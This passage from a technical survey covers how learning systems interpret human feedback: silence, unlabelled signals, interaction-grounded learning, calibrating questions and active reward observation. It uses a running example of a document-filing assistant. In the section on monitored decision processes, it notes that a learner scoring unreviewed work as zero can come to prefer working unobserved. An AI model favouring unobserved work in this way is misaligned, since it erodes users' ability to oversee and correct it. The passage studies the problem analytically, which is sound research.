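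| Current guess for contracts | Silences after filings it takes to be right | Silences after filings it takes to be wrong | Likelihood ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal" | 5 of 14 | 9 of 10 | 0.44 |
| "Sales" | 1 of 10 | 13 of 14 | 0.16 |

With the first guess, each silence multiplies the odds of "Legal" by 0.44. Four silences multiply them by about 0.04, so the algorithm switches to "Sales". When it estimates the strategy again, the user looks even more reward-focused, and the multiplier falls to 0.16. The guess remains "Sales", and the algorithm stops.

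The invoices made this possible, because the assistant had already learned from the user's rewards where they belonged. If it had seen only the four contracts, where the user stayed silent after each filing, it would have taken her silence as support for whichever guess it started with. If it guessed "Legal", she would seem to be silent after good filings, and if it guessed "Sales", after bad ones. I-SABL therefore can't learn from silence alone and needs some explicit feedback whose meaning it already knows.

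In their second volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with a learner that used the fixed assumption μ+ = μ−. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the other learner. Both learners took about the same number of steps to get half or three quarters of the task right, and I-SABL did better only after that. We would expect this if I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to infer what kind of trainer it has.

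Three quarters of the study's sessions began with a reward-focused trainer, whose silences are informative, so the study suited I-SABL. Only 26 of the 43 participants finished training even one learner. The comparison is still good evidence that strategy inference helps with real people, because their behaviour didn't have to match the model exactly.

The researchers also tested a version of I-SABL in their grid world. It kept a probability for every combination of a policy and one of three strategies, instead of using expectation–maximisation. The table compares this version with a learner that was told the right strategy.

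| Simulated trainer | Steps if told the strategy | Steps if inferring it | Explicit reactions needed when inferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 44 | 39 |
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 54 |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 15 |

Not knowing the strategy slowed learning only a little with the first two trainers. It may have slowed learning more with the punishment-focused trainer, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Even with her, the learner that inferred the strategy was much faster than the one that ignored silence, which took 191 steps. The inferring learner needed only 15 explicit reactions from her because it correctly came to read her silences as approval.

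The same approach would help the assistant that filed contracts under "Legal" and misread a reward-focused user's silence. If it starts with even odds on the two folders and on whether she is reward-focused or punishment-focused, a silence after "Legal" leaves its belief in "Legal" at 50%, whereas the fixed assumption raised it to 86%. The belief doesn't move because silence is just as likely if "Legal" is right and she only punishes as it is if "Sales" is right and she only rewards. The assistant therefore has a reason to try "Sales". If the user rewards that filing, as she does 86% of the time, its belief in "Sales" rises to about 99%.

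In both this example and the grid world, the person's true strategy was on the learner's list and never changed. If a user changed strategies, I-SABL would fit an average of the old and new strategies, which might not describe either one.

### Signals with no given meaning

Some people can't use a reward button, and others would rather teach with their own words or gestures. Grizou and colleagues therefore don't assume that the learner knows what an explicit signal means. Instead, they fix the list of possible tasks and assume that the person and the machine share expectations about which tasks and meanings are possible.

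For each candidate task, the learner supposes that this is the task the user has in mind and labels her signals accordingly. It then prefers the task whose labels make the signals most consistent. Suppose the user of the filing assistant has a blue button and a green one, and the assistant doesn't know which means "right". It considers four plans:

| Filing | Button | Plan 1: contracts in "Legal", invoices in "Accounts" | Plan 2: contracts in "Legal", invoices in "Sales" | Plan 3: contracts in "Sales", invoices in "Accounts" | Plan 4: both in "Sales" |
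|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract in "Legal" | Blue | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Invoice in "Accounts" | Blue | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Contract in "Sales" | Green | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Invoice in "Sales" | Green | wrong | right | wrong | right |

Blue would have to mean "right" once and "wrong" once under plans 2 and 3, so the assistant can reject those plans if the user doesn't make mistakes. Blue always means "right" under plan 1 and always means "wrong" under plan 4. Both of these plans fit the feedback on the four filings, so repeating the filings won't show which plan is correct.

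The assistant can tell plans 1 and 4 apart by putting a contract in "Recipes", which is wrong under every plan. The user will press green if plan 1 is true and blue if plan 4 is true, so this filing serves the same purpose as moving up the trunk of the T-shaped world. If the remaining tasks are exact opposites and don't agree about any action, the learner needs another assumption.

The learner also has to choose its actions carefully. Filing another contract in "Legal" wouldn't help the assistant decide between plans 1 and 4, because under both plans the user would press blue. An assistant that considered only its uncertainty about the task might expect to learn a lot from this action, since the plans disagree about whether a contract belongs there. The assistant has to work out which button the user would press under each plan, given what that plan implies about the buttons. Grizou and colleagues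 found, using simulated and real brain signals, that a learner needs to consider uncertainty about both the task and the signals to plan efficiently.

Brain signals are harder to use than button presses because they are noisy and don't fall into two obvious kinds. The learner has to fit a separate decoder to each candidate task's labels, and the user's real task should be the one whose labels separate the signals best. The study's real data were electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, a thesis on this method, reports that several people controlled a virtual device with their brain signals without a calibration session. The system worked out both the target each person had in mind and how to decode their signals. The thesis also describes a robot that learned to pick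 up and place objects from spoken instructions it had not been taught to understand.

Avoiding calibration is a benefit, but we can't tell from several successful users how often the method would fail in a larger group. The method also requires a limited list of tasks that includes the right one. If the user wants contracts in "Clients" and no plan on the list puts them there, the assistant will choose the wrong plan that best fits her signals.

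Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, do without such a list by giving the robot another source of evaluation. Their robot doesn't know which action a gesture refers to, but it can learn from a reward function, or from "correct" and "wrong" feedback that it already understands. If a gesture keeps appearing in situations where turning left works well, the robot learns that the gesture means "turn left". It can then follow the gesture in situations where it has little experience.

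Najar and colleagues report that this sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals, in simulation and on a real robot. The method is useful when a reliable way to evaluate actions already exists. We can't use it to learn what approval means, because the robot relies on approval, or on a reward function, to interpret everything else.

### Interaction-grounded learning

The method in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) needs neither a known signal nor a short list of tasks. The paper's examples include a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals and a smart speaker that learns how its owner shows pleasure and annoyance. In each round, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action, and observes a reaction, such as a click, a sentence or a brain recording. The action either succeeds or fails from the user's point of view, but the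 learner never sees which.

The learner looks for two things at once: a policy, and a *decoder* that turns each reaction into a number from 0 ("failure") to 1 ("success"). If it simply maximised the decoded successes, it could choose a decoder that calls every reaction a success. Xie and colleagues prevent this by comparing the policy with a reference policy that is known to do badly, such as choosing at random. A decoder that calls everything a success gives both policies the same result, so it gains nothing. The learner maximises:

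score = decoded success rate of its policy − decoded success rate of the reference policy

To connect this score to what the user wants, they assume that her reaction depends only on whether the action succeeded. Once we know that, the situation and the action tell us nothing more about how she will react. The score then equals:

(true success rate of the policy − true success rate of the reference policy) × decoder quality

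*Decoder quality* is the average decoded value after a success minus the average after a failure. It is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for a useless one, and −1 for one that gets everything backwards.

The product can be large because the learner has found a good policy and a good decoder, which makes both factors positive, or because it has found a bad policy and a reversed decoder, which makes both negative. Xie and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that the reference policy is bad enough. Suppose the assistant has four folders to choose from, its reference policy picks one at random, and it can find perfect decoders in both directions.

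| Folders the user accepts for each document | Random filings that succeed | Score of the best policy with the right decoder | Score of the worst policy with the reversed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a strict user, random filings usually fail, so the learner correctly infers that the rarer reaction means success. If the user accepts half of the folders, or if there are only two actions and one is right, the learner can't tell which reaction means success. If she accepts three folders out of four, the learner mistakes her approval for disapproval, grows more certain of this with more data, and files every document in the one folder she dislikes.

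This assumption is easier to justify than a full feedback model, because a designer can often tell how well random choices would do without knowing anything about a particular user. It suits tasks with many options and few right answers, such as typing letters or choosing one image from thousands, but is less suitable for an assistant whose ordinary choices are mostly acceptable.

The learner also has to make enough random choices before the direction of its decoder is reliable. In Xie and colleagues' algorithm, the number is 2K²/η², where K is the number of actions and η (eta) is the margin by which the right interpretation beats the reversed one. With four folders and a strict user, the margin is 0.5, and the formula gives 128 random filings, about 96 of them wrong. A real user might well stop reacting before the assistant finished, or react differently out of annoyance. Either would violate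 the assumption that her reactions depend only on success.

### Reactions that mention the action

People often mention the assistant's action when they react to it. If the assistant files a contract under "Legal", the user may say "yes, Legal" or "no, not Legal", so her words depend on the folder as well as on whether it was right. The original method can then go wrong. If the decoder treats any mention of "Legal" as a success and the policy files everything there, the decoded success rate is 100%, compared with 25% for random filing. This pair therefore scores 0.75, the same as the right policy with the right decoder.

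*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) solves this by learning a separate decoder for each action. For "Legal", the learner looks at the documents it filed there and the user's reactions. It searches for a way to predict success from the document and a way to decode success from the reaction, so that the two results agree for real document-reaction pairs and disagree for shuffled ones. All of these reactions mention the same folder, so if reactions to contracts filed there differ systematically from reactions to menus, the difference probably reflects success.

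This splits the reactions into two groups but doesn't show which group means success. The designer must know, for each action, whether a reference policy usually succeeds or fails with that action. If random filings under "Legal" are usually wrong, but the decoder labels most of the reactions to them as successes, the learner swaps the decoder's success and failure labels.

The researchers turned 271 labelled datasets into tasks of this kind. The learner guessed an example's category, and the reaction contained both the learner's guess and whether it was correct. The new method chose the right category 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the original method and 58% for a learner that saw the true reward. On 83 larger datasets, the new method reached 50%, and the learner with the true reward again reached 58%. More data therefore closed most of the gap. The new method needs more data because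 each action has its own decoder.

They also simulated a person imagining one of three digits while a machine displayed its guess. The simulated brain response combined the person's perception of the displayed digit with their judgement of whether it matched. With 1% noise, the new method guessed correctly 89% of the time, while the original stayed at about chance (33%). With 10% noise, the new method's accuracy fell to 64%. The simulator used real brain scans, but no live user took part, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would keep reacting consistently through 666 rounds.

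### When people express themselves differently

Both methods assume that everyone expresses success in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues let the meaning of a reaction vary between users, as long as each user has one way of reacting to items she likes, one to items she dislikes, and one to items she doesn't care about. The learner can then no longer use one user's reactions to interpret another's without learning how the two differ.

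Their method measures how well a user's reaction reveals which item the system showed her. Suppose a system shows one of ten images at random, so each has a 10% chance of appearing. The user likes one, dislikes one and ignores the other eight. If she ignores the image, each of those eight has a 12.5% chance of being the one she saw. If she gives a thumbs-up, there is a 100% chance that she saw the one she likes. When a reaction makes the displayed image more than twice as likely as it was before, the learner infers that she wasn't indifferent. This inference requires the assumption that people are indifferent to most randomly chosen items.

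A thumbs-down is just as informative in this example, because it identifies with certainty the image she dislikes. This is why the learner could pursue her dislikes in the two-state version, and why the three-state version also needs a definitely negative signal.

Maghakian and colleagues tested both versions on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The table compares each version with the existing system, which used a reward function that engineers had written by hand.

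| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | +0.5% | −5.1% | +33.7% |
| Three states | +6.7% | +2.9% | +7.2% |

The two-state version produced clearly more dislikes and fewer likes. For the three-state version, every 95% range included no change, so it did about as well as the existing system without a handwritten reward function. This result is the strongest evidence that interaction-grounded learning can work with real users, but the designer still had to specify which reaction was negative.

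In another test, half of 100 simulated users used words in the opposite way from the other half. The learner separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words. A third test simulated readers of five news outlets, based on Facebook data, and treated the "angry" reaction as definitely negative. The learner consistently recommended posts that these simulated readers enjoyed. But a real reader might click "angry" at the events in an article she is glad to have read, so even a signal that seems obvious can mislead a learner.

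In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the first mathematical guarantees for this setting. They assume that, for every user, the actions' success rates add up to less than half the number of actions, and that at least one action succeeds often enough to stand out. With four folders and one right answer, the success rates add up to 1, below the limit of 2.

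Zhang and colleagues also identify a weakness in using a sharp threshold. Suppose a user's reaction shows with certainty that the assistant chose the right folder, but the learner has limited data and estimates the probability at 90%. If the threshold for success is 100%, the learner records a failure. They replace the threshold with a ramp, which in this example rises from 0 at a probability of two thirds to 1 at certainty, so an estimate of 90% counts as 0.7. With perfect estimates, the decoded reward is never higher than the true reward and equals it for the best action, so the learner may undervalue the other actions but will still prefer the best one.

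In one experiment, the learner had to recognise handwritten digits. After a correct guess it saw an image of the next digit, and after a wrong guess an image of the previous one. Without ever seeing a label, it reached 90.3% accuracy on new images with the ramp and 89.4% with a sharp threshold. There were only four runs of each, and the results varied by about four percentage points between runs, though Zhang and colleagues call the ramp's improvement clear. The mathematical case for the ramp is stronger than this comparison.

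In another experiment, the learner chose between one answer from a large language model and four from a much smaller one. After each choice, it read a comment from a simulated user, and it learned from these comments to choose better answers. A language model wrote each comment after being told whether the user was satisfied. Real comments would be harder to interpret, because people can be polite about bad answers.

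### Feedback at the end of a conversation

A user may react only to the final answer in a conversation. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to tasks with several steps, assuming that success depends only on the last situation and action. The learner first practises reaching each possible final situation, then tries random actions there to learn what the user's reactions mean, and finally learns how to act from the first step onward.

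In some final situations, every action is equally good or bad. For example, a booking assistant may misunderstand a request so badly that no reply would help. The user's reaction then doesn't depend on which reply the assistant gives, so the learner can't use the connection between actions and reactions to find out whether the user is pleased. Zhang and colleagues require the designer to specify the value of such situations, such as zero when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know". They argue that without that value, no method could find the best policy from this feedback, because the learner wouldn't know whether to seek or avoid these situations.

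The method's first test was a simulated task with three steps, where the reaction meant the opposite of usual in 30% of episodes. The learner was told which kind of episode it was in but not what the difference meant. After 40,000 episodes, it succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the best possible rate of 72.9%. In a second test, with about 3,700 examples of restaurant and cinema bookings, its success rate reached 95%. Each booking had only two turns, and a language model had written the wrong options, which may have been easier to spot than a working assistant's mistakes.

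Learning over several steps also takes more data. Under the multi-step guarantee, the average loss per episode falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many episodes. In the one-step version, it falls with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. These are upper limits on the loss, and the learner may do better in practice.

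### How far up the learning has to go

Each of these methods learns part of the feedback model and assumes another part, and each can fail with a different kind of user.

| Method | What the designer fixes | A user who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | A reward counts for an action | Someone who clicks thumbs-up sarcastically |
| Learning from unlabelled signals | The list of possible tasks | Someone who wants something that isn't on it |
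| Interaction-grounded learning | Random actions usually fail | Someone who is happy with most actions |
| The version with three states | One reaction is definitely negative | Someone who uses that reaction for things she likes |

A designer could let the learner question these assumptions too, but the learner would need further assumptions to do so. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his 2020 research agenda *Learning Normativity* that a learner shouldn't have to treat anything at any level as beyond doubt. Under his criterion of "no perfect feedback", any piece of feedback might be wrong. The learner should be able to accept uncertain feedback and to reinterpret old feedback when it understands the person better. He wants the same to apply to feedback about how to interpret feedback, and so on at every higher level.

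For example, the user might tell the filing assistant, "If I say nothing, I haven't looked." This would help it interpret her silence, but she might be wrong and actually check every contract. The assistant then needs a rule for deciding how far to trust what she says about her habits, and that rule might be wrong too. Demski's answer to this regress is a learner that generalises across levels, so that what it learns at one level helps it at the others. He presents this as a research goal.

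The reply is that the interpretation only has to be good enough. The mathematics of interaction-grounded learning gives this some support. If decoder quality is above zero, even a poor decoder correctly ranks all the policies that beat the reference, given enough data. Suppose the best available decoder labels 60% of successes and 40% of failures as successes, so its quality is 0.2. Under Xie and colleagues' 2021 guarantee, the learner needs about 25 times as much data as with a perfect decoder to reach the same limit on its loss, but it can still find the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly hope that a few normative assumptions will be enough.

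This argument works only if the decoder's mistakes are spread evenly over the actions. Suppose the user never opens the "Archive" folder and so never objects to anything in it. If the decoder labels 90% of her reactions to "Archive" as successes, but only 60% of her reactions to the right folder, the learner will file everything in "Archive". A decoder can be right about most reactions and still lead the learner to the worst action, so a decoder is "good enough" only if its mistakes don't favour particular actions.

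Letting a learner reinterpret any feedback is risky too. The user who accepts three folders out of four might tell the assistant that it has her preferences backwards. A learner with a fixed assumption about random actions can't use this information, while one that may reinterpret anything could decide that she is joking. She therefore needs at least one way to correct the assistant that doesn't depend on how it interprets her, such as a stop button that works whatever it believes.

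For tasks like filing, the reply to Demski seems right, since users can eventually find misplaced documents and someone can change the assumption from outside. His criteria matter more when people can't easily notice or undo a system's mistakes, because they may then never discover that the assumption was wrong.

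## Asking early what a person's reactions mean

The methods so far infer what a reaction means from patterns in the data. An assistant that can use language could also ask the user what she wants: "Does this contract belong in 'Legal' or 'Sales'?" Or it might ask a *calibrating question*, which is about what her reactions mean: "You didn't comment on yesterday's filings. Had you looked at them, and were you content?"

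An answer about what a user's reactions mean changes what the assistant should conclude from every silence, including those already in its records, whereas an answer about her preferences tells it only where one kind of document goes. Consider the assistant that gave "Legal" and "Sales" even odds and couldn't tell whether its user was reward-focused or punishment-focused, so her silence left its belief in "Legal" at 50%. If she then explains that she clicks thumbs-up when a filing is right and ignores the rest, the assistant should reinterpret that silence and lower its belief to 14%. If she explains that she comments only on mistakes, it should raise its belief to 86%.

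A question about preferences can also help the assistant learn what a person's reactions mean. If it asks about a contract she has already left alone, and she answers "Sales", it learns where the contract belongs and also that she let a mistake pass.

### What a question is worth

An answer helps only if it could change a decision. The *value of information* measures how much it helps:

value of a question = expected result of the best decision after the answer − expected result of the best decision now

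Suppose the assistant treats silence as contentment but assigns a probability of 0.3 to this user's silence hiding displeasure. If it does, each further interaction does 0.2 units of harm, on a scale where asking a question does 1 unit. Assume for now that she answers truthfully and that the assistant can then fix the problem. With 100 interactions left, asking prevents 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 units of harm on average, so the question is well worth asking. With 10 left, it prevents 0.6 units, which is less than the harm done by asking.

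If misread silences have already pushed the 0.3 down to 0.01, the assistant values the question at 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 and never asks, even with 100 interactions left. It would need more than 500 interactions for the question to seem worthwhile, and each new silence raises that number.

Six silences in a row are enough for this to happen if the assistant assumes that a displeased user complains half the time and a contented one 5% of the time. If displeased users actually complain only 10% of the time, the probability after six silences should still be 0.24, and with 100 interactions left, asking the question would save nearly 5.

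The calculation goes wrong because its probabilities come from the feedback model that the question is supposed to test. A designer can avoid this by having the assistant ask before it has interpreted many reactions, or on a schedule that doesn't depend on its beliefs. On the first day, though, the user can only guess how she will behave. Huang and colleagues' participants could judge how positive their feedback was, but not how strict or accurate it was. It is probably better to wait until she has left a few filings alone and ask about one of those, on a date fixed in advance.

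### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that earns a reward for each action but sees that reward only if it pays a fixed cost. In the simplest version, it chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards it doesn't know, a problem called a *multi-armed bandit*. Its *regret* is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option, plus the total cost of seeing rewards.

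The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If the learner skips a question, it knows no more in the next round than it did before, and it has fewer rounds left to use the answer. A question that isn't worth asking now therefore won't be worth asking later. This supports asking early, but it assumes that the options never change.

Krueger and colleagues also explain why a learner may stop looking too soon. For example, an assistant might give the folder "Legal" an 80% chance of being right and "Sales" 20%, when each look points to the right folder 70% of the time. One look pointing to "Sales" lowers its confidence in "Legal" to 63%, so it would still choose "Legal". An assistant that considers one look at a time therefore values each at zero, so it never gives up anything to take one. But a second look pointing to "Sales" would lower its confidence in "Legal" to 42%, and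 it would switch. With 100 filings left, an assistant that plans for two looks gets 2.6 more filings right on average.

The paper's algorithm estimates how many observations it would take to change the learner's decision. It keeps observing as long as the total penalty for those observations would be small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations it never quite beat the other algorithms, but its performance held up better as the penalty per observation varied.

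In longer tasks, some situations come up whatever the learner does, like the opening position in chess, so asking what they are worth is a waste. Krueger and colleagues built a test with many such situations, and algorithms that estimated the value of each reward separately did well on it. In a different test, simulating whole plans for asking worked better. The first kind of algorithm also tended to ask too little in early episodes, when the answers would have been most useful. The researchers don't regard these small tests as a rigorous evaluation. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) later connected the problem to a form of planning that treats the learner's beliefs as part of its situation, which lets the learner consider several questions ahead.

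Calibrating questions have the same limit. If the assistant has to back up the folders every night whatever the user thinks, it has no reason to ask what her silence about the backups means.

### When the reward is there but unseen

A learner may have to change something in its surroundings before it can see a reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies this using *monitored Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task in which each action can change the situation. The monitored version adds a monitor that shows the learner either a number or nothing. In one example, the learner can push a button to switch monitoring on. It then sees its rewards but receives a penalty, so it has to accept a loss to find out how best to behave.

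In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the monitor that shows the learner its rewards could be a human supervisor. If she leaves, the learner no longer sees any reward, but the task hasn't changed, because she would still give the same rewards if she were there. Unseen reward also differs from sparse reward, where most rewards are zero and the learner sees the zeros.

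A learner that scores unseen work as zero can come to prefer working unobserved. Suppose the user reviews every daytime filing, giving +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the assistant gets 45% of them right, for an average of −0.1. If the assistant scores its night filings, which she never reviews, as 0, working at night looks better even if it makes just as many mistakes then.

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the learner does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives an example of a "hopeless" task, in which rewards are never observable. For tasks where only some rewards are hidden, *Model-Based Exploration* describes a pessimistic learner, which explores but is wary of actions that may never show a reward. A filing assistant built this way would avoid a folder that the user never opens, while one that assumed approval by default would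 favor it.

The filing assistant's closest equivalent to the button is a notification prompting the user to review a batch of documents. This takes up her attention, and the assistant still needs a feedback model to interpret her silence if she reviews the batch and says nothing.

### Choosing which question to ask

Researchers have worked longer on questions about preferences. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had a system choose which two behaviours to show a person for comparison. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes the method as *maximum volume removal*, where volume is the total weight the system gives to the possible reward functions. Each answer removes some of this weight. The system judges each comparison by the answer that would remove less, and picks the comparison for which that amount is largest.

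*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out a flaw in choosing questions by how much volume their answers are guaranteed to remove. Suppose the assistant asks the user to choose between "Legal" and "Legal". Her answer is random whatever she wants, so by this measure either answer removes half the volume, which is the most any question can guarantee. A choice between "Legal" and "Sales" scores no better, even if the two start out equally likely and she answers correctly 90% of the time. The method also tends to offer people options that are almost equally good or equally bad, which makes the questions hard to answer.

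*Mutual information*, the expected reduction in uncertainty, is 0 bits for the pointless question and about 0.53 bits for the useful one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this measure because earlier work had found that it gave consistently better results.

An assistant could choose calibrating questions the same way, by picking the one whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the user's habits. But it might then ask in detail about habits that affect none of its decisions. Choosing questions by their value of information avoids this, because a question has value only if its answer could change a decision.

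### Language models that ask before acting

Clarifying questions are still rare in practice, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). Training may be part of the reason, since someone who rates a single reply can't see whether a question would have led to a better answer later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead trains models on preferences that account for the next turn. This improved their performance on question answering, and the method could also teach them when a question was unnecessary.

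Other systems calculate the value of a question during the interaction. The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected benefit of a question with the mental effort it demands from the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also account for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean and simulates the user's answers to several possible questions. It asks only if that seems better than acting now. After studying examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences in a simulated household task. A model trained specifically to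 ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

When simulated users could correct wrong answers in a second task, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. This is sensible if people correct mistakes. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of being wrong, and it loses 2 points for a mistake the user corrects, 10 for one she doesn't, and 1 for asking a question. If she corrects every mistake, acting at once loses 0.6 points on average, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If she corrects only 10% of them, acting at once loses about 2.8 points, so it should ask. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on the same assumption about silence as before. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR performed reasonably well with an inaccurate user model, but they haven't tested it on real users.

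In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested their method on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 28% before training and 78% after. With no questions, it recovered 15% before training and 14% after, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

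They then had 76 people describe photographs for an image generator to recreate, with help from the trained or the untrained model.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained model also produced images closer to the photographs. But the participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they had a clearer goal than most users do. The researchers also measured similarity instead of satisfaction.

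The participants' reasons for stopping matter too. One version of the training used simulated users who quit at random, however good the questions were, and gave no clear advantage. Real people quit sooner when the questions were better. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, an assistant that takes quitting for impatience would misread why they stopped.

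Models also seem to stop asking questions too early when the choice is theirs. In simulation, the trained models asked fewer questions when they could decide when to stop, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort. Both results support asking calibrating questions on a schedule.

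All these systems ask about the current request, not about what a user's earlier reactions meant. Researchers could test calibrating questions by adapting the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), where an agent has to make a plan while another party holds some of the facts. A solver computes how much worse the plan would be without each fact. In an adapted version, the hidden fact could be a simulated user's feedback strategy, and the solver could compute how much worse the agent does without knowing it.

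### Telling people how the learner will interpret them

A designer can also bring people's reactions closer to the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. The *partial return* model assumes that people prefer the route that collects more reward, while the *regret* model assumes that they prefer the route with better decisions. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing it under partial return, but under regret, buying the ticket is a mistake whether or not it wins.

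The researchers taught all participants the same rewards, then tried three ways of steering them: showing them each route's score under the model, training them to apply the model, and changing only the wording of the question. The table compares each of these groups with a group the researchers didn't steer.

| Method | Model | People (steered / not steered) | Did choices move towards the model? | Did the learned rewards lead to good behaviour more often? |
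|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
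| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score isn't practical, because it requires knowing the rewards the system is trying to learn. Training is practical and can work, but most of the groups were tiny, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. In the third row, people followed the model more closely, but the learner still did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return leaving some rewards impossible to identify. Getting people to fit a model doesn't help much if the model has this flaw.

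People may also find a model too tiring to apply. Those trained on regret had to calculate it and then learn a new task, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. The untrained group already fit the regret model fairly well, so a designer might do better to choose a model close to people's habits. Instructions can also do harm. Telling the Pac-Man volunteers that silence would count as good made their feedback less useful.

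The filing assistant could announce, "If you leave a filing alone for a week, I'll treat it as correct." This might prompt some displeased users to speak up. It won't help a user who never read the notice or never opened the folder, so the assistant should expect somewhat more displeased users to complain, but not all of them.

### Answers need a feedback model too

A user who is too polite to complain may also be too polite to answer honestly. In the earlier example, suppose that a contented user always says she is content, and a displeased user also says she is content 60% of the time. The assistant then hears of displeasure only 12% of the time. With 100 interactions left, the benefit of asking falls from 6 to 2.4, which still outweighs the burden of the question. But after a reassuring answer, the assistant should still assign a 20% probability to hidden displeasure. An assistant that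 takes the answer at face value sets this probability to zero and sees no reason to ask again.

The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. In a follow-up experiment with unpredictable routes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant to draw attention to where the vehicle would end up, but the only statistically significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions. A question such as "You were happy with yesterday's filings, weren't you?" encourages a yes much more openly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their judgements because they believed their answers would train a system, so a user might tell the assistant how she thinks she ought to react.

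Questions about facts are safer. "Did you open the folder yesterday?" is less embarrassing than "Were you content?", and the assistant may be able to check the answer in its records. With the user's consent, a designer could plant a few obvious mistakes, such as a bank statement in "Recipes", and count how many she reports. This resembles the trunk of the T-shaped world, where the right move was known in advance. But it only measures her response to obvious mistakes, and she may overlook subtler ones more often.

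### How often to ask again

People's feedback strategies change, so an answer from a user's first week could be misleading months later. The argument for asking early and then stopping assumed that nothing changes.

We can estimate a sensible interval. Let T be the number of interactions between questions, and let λ (lambda) be the chance per interaction that her habits change in a way that makes the assistant misread her. A question costs 1, or 1/T per interaction. After a change, the assistant misreads her for about T/2 interactions, at 0.2 each:

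cost per interaction ≈ 1/T + λ × 0.2 × T/2

This is lowest when T = √(10/λ). If her habits change about once in 250 interactions, the assistant should ask every 50, for a total loss of about 0.04 per interaction. An assistant that never asks again will eventually lose 0.2 per interaction. The interval doesn't have to be exact. If her habits actually change only once in 1,000 interactions, asking every 50 gives a loss of 0.025, compared with 0.02 at the best interval of 100.

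One question every 50 filings is also far less tiring than the permission prompts that people learn to click through. If the questions still annoy her, the assistant could ask when something is likely to have changed her habits, such as a new version of the software or a busier job, and ask less often otherwise.

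## Combining several kinds of feedback

Every calibrating question takes up some of the user's attention. She also provides evidence without extra effort, for example when she moves a document weeks later, searches for it in the wrong folder, or frowns at the screen. An assistant can use a second signal to detect that it has misread the first, provided the two are prone to different errors.

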